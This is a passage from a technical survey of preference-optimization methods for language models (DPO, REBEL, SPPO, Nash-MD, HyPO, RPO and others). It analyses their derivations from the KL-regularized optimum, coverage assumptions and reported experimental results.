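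Several objectives work similarly. Suppose labelers compared responses for helpfulness, r₁, a separate model scores harmlessness, r₂, and the goal is w r₁ + (1−w) r₂. Solving the optimum for r₁ gives the loss

−log σ( ( β h(y_w,y_l) − (1−w)[ r₂(x,y_w) − r₂(x,y_l) ] ) / w )

The harmlessness scores are used directly, so any error in them changes the target policy. A small w makes such errors more harmful to fitting, because dividing by w magnifies errors in both terms.

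The sign of the added term is easy to get wrong. *A-IPO* (2025) infers the user's intent and writes the reward as the usual log-ratio term plus λ times the response's similarity to that intent, plus a constant for the prompt and intent. A policy that satisfies this identity is optimal for r − λ × similarity, just as R-DPO's policy is optimal for r minus a length penalty. With a positive λ and the same labels, the policy moves less toward responses that match the intent than it would under plain DPO. The paper proves, assuming full support, that the formula can represent any Bradley–Terry reward, but this is true with either sign.

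### REBEL: regression onto reward differences

A binary label records which response won but not by how much. If a reward model is available, the policy can learn from the size of the gap. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, do this in rounds. In each round, the current policy π_t serves as the reference, and the optimum is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) exp( η r(x,y) )

where η plays the part of 1/β. They invert this formula, subtract one response from another to remove Z(x), and fit the result by least squares:

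( (1/η) [ log( π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) − log( π_θ(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x) ) ] − [ r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ] )²

This loss needs a reward model and fresh samples, so it isn't a direct loss in the sense that DPO is. The loss itself doesn't need a preference model, so the Bradley–Terry assumption matters only if the reward model was trained on comparisons.

If every round is exact, T rounds with a moving reference give a policy proportional to π_0 exp(ηT r), so the penalty for leaving the initial policy gets weaker with each round. Ten rounds with η = 1 give the same policy as a single optimization with β = 0.1, where C took more than 99.9% of the probability in the three-response example. Keeping a fixed trade-off with the original model requires a reward that includes a penalty for leaving it.

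Gao and colleagues assume only that each regression has an average squared error of at most ε on the sampled pairs. One of the policies from the T rounds then falls short of a comparison policy's reward by at most order √(1/T) + √(Cε), where C is the largest ratio of the comparison policy's probabilities to those of the distribution that supplies the second response. The result depends on coverage through C, but it does not require the formula to hold for every response.

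The summarization experiments in the REBEL paper isolate the value of reward gaps fairly well. They compare REBEL with an iterative DPO that samples new responses in the same way but converts the reward model's scores into binary labels. With 2.8-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 rated REBEL's summaries above human-written ones 70.2% of the time, against 63.1% for iterative DPO, and divergence from the starting model was similar (29.0 and 28.1). With 1.4-billion-parameter models, the win rates were 55.1% and 47.2%.

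More rounds did not always help. In an experiment where each round used the whole dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 34.5 after the first round to 30.0 after the third. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The weakening penalty could also have contributed.

### Games between policies

IPO compares responses against a fixed opponent, the distribution that produced the data. Game-theoretic methods let the opponent change with the policy. The goal is a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy. In the cyclic example, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, whatever the reference policy was.

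A standard algorithm for such games multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its win rate:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) exp( η P(y beats π_t) )

This update is the closed-form optimum again, with the current policy as the reference and the win rate against it as the reward. With cyclic preferences, the policy can circle the equilibrium without settling, so the usual guarantee applies to the average of all the policies. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that this average approaches the equilibrium at a rate of order 1/√T after T updates, if the network can represent every update. Using the average would mean storing and running dozens of language models, which is impractical.

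Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, get a guarantee for the last policy by adding a KL penalty toward the original model, with strength τ. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms a mixture of the current and original policies:

π_mix(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y|x)^(ητ)

It then multiplies π_mix by exp(η P(y beats π_mix)) and normalizes. With a suitable schedule for η, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the last policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). At the equilibrium, the closed form has the same policy on both sides:

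π⋆(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( P(y beats π⋆) / τ )

However, the language model version of Nash-MD never inserts this solution. It samples one response from the policy and another from a mixture, compares them with a preference model, and follows a policy gradient. The convergence theorem is about exact updates to a table of probabilities. This gap between theorem and training method is common. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that several later methods with better guarantees also update distributions directly. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise proves that the last policy converges under a mirror-descent update of the distribution.

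Wu and colleagues bring the formula back into the loss. Their method, SPPO, samples responses from π_t, estimates each one's win rate with a preference model, and minimizes

( log( π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) − η [ P(y beats π_t) − 1/2 ] )²

DPO and REBEL cancel the partition function, whereas SPPO replaces log Z with η/2. Wu and colleagues justify this by assuming that a coin flip decides the winner of every pair, but then every response has a win rate of one half and there is nothing to learn. When win rates differ, log Z is larger than η/2. If one of two equally likely responses always beats the other, their win rates are 0.75 and 0.25. With η = 1, log Z is then 0.53 instead of 0.5, a small error. With η = 10, it is 6.8 instead of 5, and SPPO's target probabilities add up to about 6.1, so no policy can match both.

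The policy gradient provides a better justification for SPPO's constant. While π_θ still equals π_t, subtracting any constant from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the wrong constant does no harm until the policy has moved. Using a constant also lets SPPO set a separate target for each response, whereas a loss on pairs fixes only the gap between two log-ratios, so both can fall together. With hard labels, SPPO aims to raise the winner's log-ratio to η/2 and lower the loser's to −η/2.

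Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of update but takes differences, so that log Z cancels. It fits the policy's implicit reward to win rates against the current policy, using a cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. Its practical version is further from the theory because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it uses the ordinary DPO loss in repeated rounds. Rosset and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 7% to 33%, but they used GPT-4 both as the judge and as a source of responses. The result is therefore evidence for repeated training on strong feedback more than for the Nash derivation.

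IPO becomes a game-theoretic method when its opponent is the current policy. Munos and colleagues note that online IPO approximates the equilibrium through a special case of Nash-MD. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) builds on this connection with a loss that fits differences in log-ratios to differences in win rates divided by β.

SPPO updates its reference every round, so, like REBEL, it can drift away from the original model. The preference models that supply the win rates can be small (the one Wu and colleagues used has 0.4 billion parameters) and may be unreliable on unfamiliar text. *RSPO* (2025) adds a penalty for moving away from the original model to limit this drift, and *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) includes such a penalty from the start.

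*S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts SPPO's win-rate margins according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning. This changes the target but not the step that uses the formula. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples N responses to a prompt and applies exponential updates to the probabilities of those N alone. The partition function is then a sum of N terms, so the method can compute the closed form directly without inverting it.

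### The formula one token at a time

The losses so far treat a response as a single choice. In the token-level optimum from the previous section, a quantity q takes the place of the reward. Wu and colleagues restate a result from a follow-up to the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, in which q is the soft value V of the response so far, including the new token. One can compute V backwards from the final reward:

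V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( V(s,a)/β )

where s is an unfinished response, the sum is over possible next tokens a, and (s,a) is s with a added. With its normalizing term written out, the optimal policy is

π⋆(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( [ V(s,a) − V(s) ] / β )

Each token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, is the change in soft value that the token causes. Over a whole response, these changes add up to the final reward minus V(x), the value before the first token. Since V(x) is β log Z(x), the sum is the same implicit reward as before, so the DPO loss does not change.

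A small example shows what the policy has to encode. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy chooses the first token, "a" or "b", with equal probability. After "a", it finishes with a reward of 0 or 2, with equal probability. After "b", the reward is always 1. The average reward is 1 in both cases, but the soft value is 1.43 after "a" and 1 after "b", because the exponential gives more weight to the better ending. The optimal policy chooses "a" 61% of the time. If it then reaches the good ending, the log-ratios of "a" and the final token are 0.19 and 0.57, which add up to 0.76, or 2 − log Z.

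A high log-ratio on a token means that good endings have become more likely or better, given how the reference policy continues. A labeler need not like the token itself. We also cannot recover a "true" reward for each token from comparisons, because moving reward from one token to another changes neither the total nor anyone's choices.

### Losses without the reference ratio

Some losses keep the comparison but drop the reference policy. SimPO, as Raheja and Pochhi give it, scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires a margin γ:

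−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

ORPO combines an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response with a term that compares the odds of the two responses. SLiC-HF had already combined a supervised term with one that penalizes the policy unless the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the other's by a set margin. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF as concurrent with DPO.

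PPO-based RLHF does the reverse. It keeps the reference ratio and has the same objective as DPO, but never inserts the solution. It samples a response from the current policy and adjusts that response's probability in proportion to

r(x,y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − b(x)

where b is a baseline that reduces noise. This would work even if nobody knew the closed form. But the methods are closer than this makes them look. Wu and colleagues point out that, for samples from the current policy, this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the squared expression above. At the closed-form optimum, the expression is zero for every response if b(x) = β log Z(x). Policy gradients and the regression losses therefore reduce the same error, and differ in which responses they measure it on.

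| Method | Regularizer | Where the formula enters | Conditions it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL to a fixed reference | Inverted, then put into the Bradley–Terry model | Unrestricted policy, full support, Bradley–Terry, exact fit |
| IPO | KL to a fixed reference | Inverted with a win rate as the reward | As DPO without Bradley–Terry; independent pairs from one distribution |
| f-divergence DPO | f-divergence from a fixed reference | Inverted with f′ in place of the logarithm | As DPO; f′ invertible and undefined at zero |
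| R-DPO, several objectives | KL to a fixed reference | Inverted after adding a known term to the reward | As DPO; correct added term |
| REBEL | KL to the previous policy | Inverted each round, then fitted to reward gaps | Small average error, coverage, accurate reward |
| Nash-MD | KL to a mixture of current and original policies | Applied directly in the exact algorithm; not inserted in the language model version | Unrestricted policy and exact updates, for the theorem |
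| SPPO | KL to the previous policy | Inverted each round, with log Z replaced by η/2 | Representable updates, accurate win rates, log Z near η/2 |
| DNO | KL to the previous policy | Inverted each round, then fitted to win rates; the practical version uses DPO's loss | Representable updates, coverage, accurate win rates |
| SimPO | No penalty toward a reference | Nowhere | None tied to a reference; logistic choice model with a margin |
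| ORPO | Supervised loss on preferred responses | Nowhere | None |
| PPO-based RLHF | KL to a fixed reference | Nowhere; describes the target only | Bradley–Terry, through the reward model |

Raheja and Pochhi treat it as established that SimPO outperforms DPO. If so, a loss can train a good chat model without matching the optimum of the KL-penalized problem, and DPO's success need not come from matching it either. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) traces several defects of DPO-style losses, including degenerate minima, to the substitution.

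The reference policy may still matter even though SimPO succeeds without one in its loss. Training normally starts from a supervised model, and a small learning rate or an early stop can keep the policy close to that model without a penalty. SimPO also differs from DPO in its length normalization and margin, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the reference ratio. A clean test would remove only the ratio from DPO's loss.

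Nor does it show that inverting an optimum is a mistake, because SimPO's loss without the margin has such a derivation too. Maximize the reward minus the policy's average of

(β/|y|) ( log π(y|x) − 1 )

Setting the derivative to zero gives r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x) + λ(x), and putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives SimPO with γ = 0. The regularizer is a kind of length-dependent entropy bonus with no reference policy. The same construction works for any score that rises with a response's probability and falls to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. A derivation from some optimum is therefore easy to find, and it is weak evidence that a loss will train a good model. The margin γ is harder to justify this way, because with γ = 1 and two equally scored responses, the loss assigns each a 27% chance of winning, and these chances do not add up to one.

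## Theorems on missing support and thin coverage

Language models satisfy full support almost automatically, but their coverage can still be too thin to learn from. Several theorems describe how DPO and two-stage RLHF can treat responses that have zero probability under the reference policy or are missing from the data.

### Three ways for a response to be missing

A response can have zero probability under the reference policy, and so under the closed-form optimum too. Its implicit reward is then undefined.

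If the reference policy gives a response a tiny but positive probability, the implicit reward for that response exists, and unlimited data would determine it. But with a realistic number of comparisons, labelers may never see the response.

The comparisons can also lack a response that the reference policy often produces. This happens when the compared responses come from other models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. Developers use it to train much smaller models, which may have habits that don't appear in any of the dataset's responses.

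A language model's softmax output layer gives every token a nonzero probability because it exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total. Truncated sampling sets some of these probabilities to zero, for example by keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. Comparisons sampled this way cannot contain a response that requires an excluded token. The DPO loss normally uses the untruncated probabilities, so such a response still has a nonzero probability, but no comparison constrains it directly.

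Even without truncation, positive probabilities can be extremely small. The models of Ziegler and colleagues could write more than 10^112 different continuations, so at least one has a reference probability below 10^−112.

### Four measures of coverage

Measures of coverage use the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is how many times as likely a response is under a policy as under the reference policy. The reference policy is in the denominator because the theory usually assumes that it generated the data. If another model generated the data, that model's probabilities belong there instead, but developers often cannot obtain them.

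Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a common one with reference probability 0.999 and a rare one with 0.001.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | Largest ratio π/π_ref for any policy and response | 1,000 |
| Coverage within a KL ball | Largest ratio among policies with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε | About 130 for ε = 0.5 |
| Single-policy concentrability | Average ratio over the responses of one chosen policy | 1.001 if it always gives the common response; 250 if it gives each half the time |
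| All-policy concentrability | Largest such average for any policy | 1,000 |

Smaller numbers mean better coverage. The last two definitions follow *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). Other papers use the largest ratio instead of the average.

The amount of data a method needs depends on whether its guarantee uses single-policy or all-policy concentrability. If the common response is better, a method with a single-policy guarantee needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1.001 to compete with the policy that always gives that response. A method with an all-policy guarantee may need a thousand times as many, because its estimate for the rare response could be wrong. Huang and colleagues report that the known guarantees for DPO and PPO depend on all-policy concentrability, while pessimistic methods such as their χPO achieve single-policy guarantees.

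The ratio can be large even when the KL divergence is small. If the rare response had a reference probability of one in a million, a policy could produce it 5% of the time, a ratio of about 50,000, with a divergence of only 0.5.

### A DPO minimizer that RLHF cannot produce

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three responses. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of one half each and never gives C. The data contain one comparison, which A won against B. The DPO loss is then

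log( 1 + (π(B)/π(A))^β )

The DPO loss is lowest when B has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided between A and C. A policy that gives A 10% and C 90% therefore minimizes the loss. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because the closed-form optimum gives C zero probability. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies RLHF can produce are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

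The word "proper" depends on C having zero reference probability. If C has any positive reference probability, each DPO minimizer has a well-defined implicit reward. A reward model that learned this reward would fit the comparisons equally well, and its closed-form optimum would be the same policy. With β = 0.1 and a reference probability of 0.001 for C, RLHF would also give A 10% and C 90% if the reward model scored C just 0.84 above A. Huang and colleagues rule out the original example by convention, setting DPO's objective to minus infinity for any policy that uses a response the reference policy never gives.

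Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, using neural networks for the policy and the reward model. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. A later section covers their larger benchmarks.

### Song and colleagues' separation theorem

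Xu and colleagues' example has two further weaknesses. A always beats B, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and the learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong. Song and colleagues remove both weaknesses by assuming that true rewards are bounded and that DPO's implicit reward, after adjusting for the partition function, has a mean squared error of at most ε over the reference policy's responses. They prove that even under these generous assumptions, some policy that meets the error bound has an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

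Their construction also uses a response C with zero reference probability. For example, let A and B each have reference probability one half, and let all three responses have the same true reward, so the reference policy is already optimal. With β = 0.1, suppose the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0.01 too low. Their probabilities are then exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 times their optimal values, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to C. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but the KL divergence is infinite because C has zero reference probability. The DPO loss is still at its minimum, since the errors on A and B are equal and the difference between their rewards is therefore exactly right.

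If C's reference probability is tiny instead of zero, the divergence is finite but can still be large. At a reference probability of 10^−100, the same policy has a KL divergence of about 21.6, which gives a penalty of 2.16 units of reward, and the mean squared error hardly changes. In an appendix, Song and colleagues consider a response with reference probability 1/n⁴ whose reward is too high by n. The mean squared error is 1/n², which shrinks as n grows, while the KL divergence averaged over the reference policy's responses grows roughly in proportion to n/β. The one-in-10,000 response in an earlier section is the case n = 10.

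Two-stage RLHF has a safeguard here because it estimates the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. If the policy starts producing C 9.5% of the time, C appears in the samples and incurs a penalty. DPO computes log-ratios only for responses in the dataset, so the log-ratio for C never enters the loss.

The theorem also requires the reward model's output to lie between −R′ and R′. For the closed-form optimum of such a reward,

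KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

because the divergence equals the policy's average reward divided by β, minus log Z, and log Z is at least the reference policy's average reward divided by β. Song and colleagues then bound how far each method falls short of the best achievable objective.

| Method | Shortfall, up to a constant factor | Coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | C_global × √ε | Global |
| Two-stage RLHF with bounded rewards | C_KL × √ε | Within a KL ball of radius 2R′/β |

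ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward, and C_global and C_KL are the coverage measures defined above. C_KL is never larger than C_global, so RLHF's guarantee is at least as good as DPO's. The first row shows that global coverage is sufficient for DPO as well as necessary, but only if the implicit reward is accurate. A later section covers Gopalan and colleagues' finding that global coverage is not sufficient when the policy class is misspecified.

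Coverage within a KL ball is still a demanding condition for text. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the radius is 20, and a policy inside the ball can assign almost 9% probability to the 10^−100 response. The constant is then around 10^99. RLHF is much safer than this constant suggests, because the closed form limits the ratio directly. If the rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the optimum cannot multiply a reference probability by more than exp(2R′/β), here about 500 million, so the 10^−100 response stays negligible. Using this ratio in the theorem's proof gives a much smaller constant, but 500 million is still too large to be reassuring.

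RLHF's advantage therefore depends on both bounded rewards and a penalty computed on the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded output could fail in the same way as DPO. The negative result is also a worst-case result, because it shows that some inaccurate policy satisfies the accuracy condition, but training that starts at the reference policy may not reach that policy.

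### When a network can fill the gap

The counterexamples treat responses as unrelated, so comparisons between A and B give no information about C. A neural network, however, can generalize from one response to another. Suppose the reference policy gives each of three responses a probability of one third, and the network makes reward proportional to a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. If comparisons establish that B's reward is 1 higher than A's, then C's reward must be 1 higher than B's. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Only C becomes more likely, although no labeler saw it, and B becomes less likely even though labelers prefer it to A.

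Song and colleagues prove that this can happen with policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalization. The data can leave out the best response and still cover the features well. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, they drew 10,000 comparisons from the first 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. When they removed the features and treated 500 responses as unrelated, with comparisons covering only half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, which included some very poor responses.

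How well a real language model generalizes in this way has to be tested empirically, because ratios of response probabilities don't measure it. These ratios can also make coverage look worse than it is, since two paraphrases count as entirely different responses.

### HyPO: a KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues used their analysis to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). In principle, one could give DPO the same guarantee as RLHF by discarding every policy whose KL divergence from the reference exceeds 2R′/β. Searching through all policies is impossible, so HyPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss instead:

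L_HyPO = L_DPO + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of existing comparisons and samples new responses from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence. The new responses need no labels or reward model.

For summarization, Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on a dataset of Reddit posts, repeated each run with three random seeds and used GPT-4 as the judge. For chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback.

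| Task and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 1.4 billion parameters: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summarization, 1.4 billion parameters: KL from reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summarization, 2.8 billion parameters: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summarization, 2.8 billion parameters: KL from reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 28.4% | 30.7% |
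| Chat: MT-Bench, average score out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarization results fit the theory well. HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and produced better summaries. When the researchers trained the larger model for five passes over the data instead of one, DPO drifted further from the reference than HyPO. However, they used the same β of 0.05 for both methods, so HyPO had a stronger penalty overall. A comparison with DPO at several larger values of β would show how much of the gain depends on the fresh samples.

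The chat results are weaker evidence. The original Llama model scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.10 on MT-Bench, so on MT-Bench HyPO only avoided the drop that DPO caused. HyPO's chat runs also penalized length, which the DPO loss does not. Average scores on five academic benchmarks were nearly the same, at 65.3 for DPO and 65.5 for HyPO.

HyPO trains much more slowly than DPO, taking four to five hours instead of one to two on summarization and 18 hours instead of three on chat. Its summaries also had a lower win rate than PPO's. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not fully explain the advantage of online reinforcement learning, and they suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

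### How the sampling distribution changes learning

If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and unlimited comparisons cover every response, DPO has the same optimum whichever distribution the responses come from. With finite training, the distribution affects how quickly the policy learns about each response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai et al., 2025) derives an approximate formula for one gradient step. The change in a response's log-ratio is proportional to its frequency in the data times the gap between its actual win rate and the win rate that the current policy implies. The policy therefore learns slowly about rare responses, even when the win rates it implies for them are far from the actual ones.

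Under this formula, the probability of a response that never appears in the data does not change, but the formula omits normalization, which can change that probability indirectly. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the data contain only comparisons in which A beats B. If training multiplies A's weight by e and divides B's by e, the three weights add up to 0.67. After rescaling, C's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15 because the rejected response, B, was much more probable than the preferred one, A.

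Online training can improve coverage over successive batches. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study a version of DPO that samples each new batch from the latest policy but keeps the original reference policy in the loss. The first batch has to be large enough to overcome the initial policy's poor coverage. Once it has moved the policy toward the optimum, the next batch contains more of the responses that the optimal policy favors, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

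To reach an error of ε, this method needs on the order of C log(1/ε) comparisons, where C measures how well policies near the optimum cover it in terms of features. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that any learner restricted to samples from the initial policy can need on the order of C/ε². Ignoring constants, with C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this method needs about 4,600 comparisons, while the restricted learner can need ten million. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the optimum, that log-probabilities are linear in known features up to normalization, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Even with fresh samples, the first batch must still be of order C, so poor coverage makes it large. A second method avoids this by choosing informative responses in advance, and it needs only two rounds.

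The sampling distribution can change the optimum itself when labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. IPO's optimum always depends on it, because IPO rewards a response for its win rate against that distribution. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, under any fixed sampling distribution, IPO can fail to rank first a response that beats every other one. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. With uniform sampling, and counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win, A has a win rate of 0.57 and B has 0.62, so IPO favors B. If A and B each make up 45% of the samples and C only 10%, A's win rate is 0.56 and B's is 0.50, so IPO favors A.

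This reversal cannot happen under the Bradley–Terry model, where stronger responses have higher win rates against any set of opponents. But the gaps between win rates still depend on sampling. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on the preferences, sampling more from the better responses widens the gaps between them, so the trained policy becomes more concentrated.

### When a model's outputs become its next training data

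The same effect can compound over rounds. Chen and colleagues model a pipeline in which part of the data comes from the current policy and the reference policy may also follow it. In this report's notation, the update for IPO is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^α π_ref(y|x)^(1−α) exp( P(y beats μ_t) / β )

Here α controls how closely the reference follows the current policy, and α = 0 keeps the reference fixed. The opponents come from μ_t, which draws a fraction λ of its responses from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source.

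Cyclic preferences can make this process oscillate. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Suppose the reference is fixed and gives the three responses equal probability, and all data comes from the current policy. The equal split is then unstable when β is below about 0.096, and a small imbalance grows into a lasting oscillation. When β is above about 0.144, the process converges from any starting point. If the reference instead always equals the previous policy, the equal split is unstable for any β.

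With a clear ranking, the risk is collapse. When α = 1, the preference for the best response accumulates every round until the policy gives nothing else. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but its protection can be weak. Setting π_{t+1} equal to π_t in the update gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( P(y beats μ) / (β(1−α)) )

With α = 0.9, the policy therefore converges to the same policy it would reach with a fixed reference and β/10 in place of β. Adding diverse outside data does not remove this effect. Chen and colleagues find the same qualitative behavior for an iterative version of DPO.

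They tested the IPO update on 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly ranked sets of preferences among four responses, which they constructed from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. Oscillations grew and diversity fell as α or λ/β increased. They calculated these results with tables of probabilities and did not train a language model. The cycles also arose partly because they picked a rating criterion at random for each pair of responses when constructing the sets. The simulations support the mathematics but do not show how often real pipelines oscillate.

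Kim, Yun and colleagues' optimistic result is compatible with these warnings. In their setting, the reference is fixed and the labels are Bradley–Terry, so the optimum is the same in every round. In Chen and colleagues' pipeline, the target changes with the policy.

### The limit set by the KL penalty

Even perfect learning would leave some good responses out of reach. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the closed form implies

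π⋆(y|x) ≤ π_ref(y|x) exp(R_max/β)

The same limit applies to the total probability of any set of responses, such as all correct proofs of a theorem, however improbable each one is. Suppose a correct proof has a reward of 1, anything else has a reward of 0, and the reference policy writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds about once in 45,000 attempts. With β = 0.05, it succeeds about a third of the time. Lowering β would raise the probability of an equally rare set of wrong answers just as much if the reward model scored them as correct proofs.

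Finding rare responses is also expensive. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the coverage of the optimum as the largest ratio π⋆/π_ref. They cite a proof that online DPO can need at least on the order of

min{ coverage of the optimum, exp(R_max/β) }

reward labels. With β = 0.05 in the proof example, this is about 330 million. The reason is that online DPO samples from its current policy with no incentive to try anything new, so it has to come across a good response by chance.

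XPO, a variant of online DPO with an exploration bonus, needs a number of labels that does not depend on coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to computation. Any algorithm that accesses the model by sampling from it can need that many samples, even if it uses labels for only a few.

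## Reward regularizers and pessimistic objectives

DPO trains only on how well the reward fits the comparisons. When few comparisons involve a response, many rewards fit about equally well, and training may settle on one that gives that response a very high value. Among the rewards that fit, a pessimistic method favors one under which even the best policy gains little. An optimistic method favors one under which the best policy gains a lot, so that the policy generates rarely compared responses and labelers can judge them. The closed form makes both methods practical because it gives the value of the best policy without having to search for that policy.

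### Penalizing the value of the best policy

Let ℓ(r) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward r on the comparisons. A first attempt at pessimism would choose the r that minimizes

ℓ(r) + α max_π { E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

where α sets the strength of the pessimism. This has no minimum. Subtracting the same number from every reward lowers the second term and leaves ℓ(r) unchanged, so one could go on subtracting forever. The remedy is to measure the value against the average reward of a fixed baseline policy, π_base:

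V(r) = max_π { E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) } − E_base[r]

The maximum is β log Z. Writing π_r for the optimal policy under r, the inverted formula gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this into the baseline's average reward makes β log Z cancel:

V(r) = −β E_base[ log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Now V depends on r only through π_r, and so does ℓ(r), which becomes the DPO loss. The search over rewards turns into a search over policies, with the loss

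L_DPO(π) − αβ E_base[ log π(y|x) ]

plus a constant. The second term is the ordinary supervised loss on responses from the baseline.

If the baseline is the reference policy, V(r) equals β KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). This follows more quickly from the first section's identity, because V(r) is the reference policy's shortfall from the maximum. In the three-response example, the optimum scores 1.03 and the reference policy 0.70, and the difference of 0.33 equals β KL(π_ref ‖ π⋆). This divergence runs in the opposite direction to the usual KL penalty. It averages over the reference policy's responses, so a fixed sample of them is enough to estimate it, whereas HyPO's penalty needs new responses from the policy being trained.

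Two groups published this derivation in the same month. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calls its version VPO, in which the sign in front of α determines whether the method is pessimistic or optimistic. The VPO paper removes the arbitrary offset by requiring rewards to average zero under a "calibration policy", which serves the same purpose as the baseline.

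### How the baseline treats unseen responses

The choice of baseline determines what happens to responses that nobody compared. Suppose that, in the earlier three-response example with β = 1, the data compare only A and B, and B wins 73% of the time. DPO then fixes the ratio of B to A at 1.63 but leaves the probability of C undetermined. A small α determines the probability of C while barely changing that ratio.

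| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | Undetermined | 1.63 times A | Undetermined |
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Preferred responses in the data | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 |

With the reference policy as baseline, C keeps its reference probability of exactly 0.20. The method doesn't treat C as bad, because lowering C's reward would also lower the baseline's average. Using the preferred responses as baseline is much more pessimistic, since C never appears in the supervised term and the policy gives it zero probability.

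Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline in their experiments. Their theory needs a baseline that the data cover, and the preferred responses meet this requirement by construction. Cen and colleagues discuss both choices and note that the second resembles DPO-Positive, which others had introduced earlier to stop DPO from lowering the probability of preferred answers.

Liu and colleagues argue that increasing β, the strength of DPO's built-in KL penalty, can't replace the supervised term. For any one pair, β changes the size of DPO's gradient, but the gradient still only raises one log-probability relative to another. The supervised term changes the gradient's direction. The table supports them on this point, since the comparisons between A and B leave C undetermined at every value of β.

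### What the pessimistic versions guarantee and achieve

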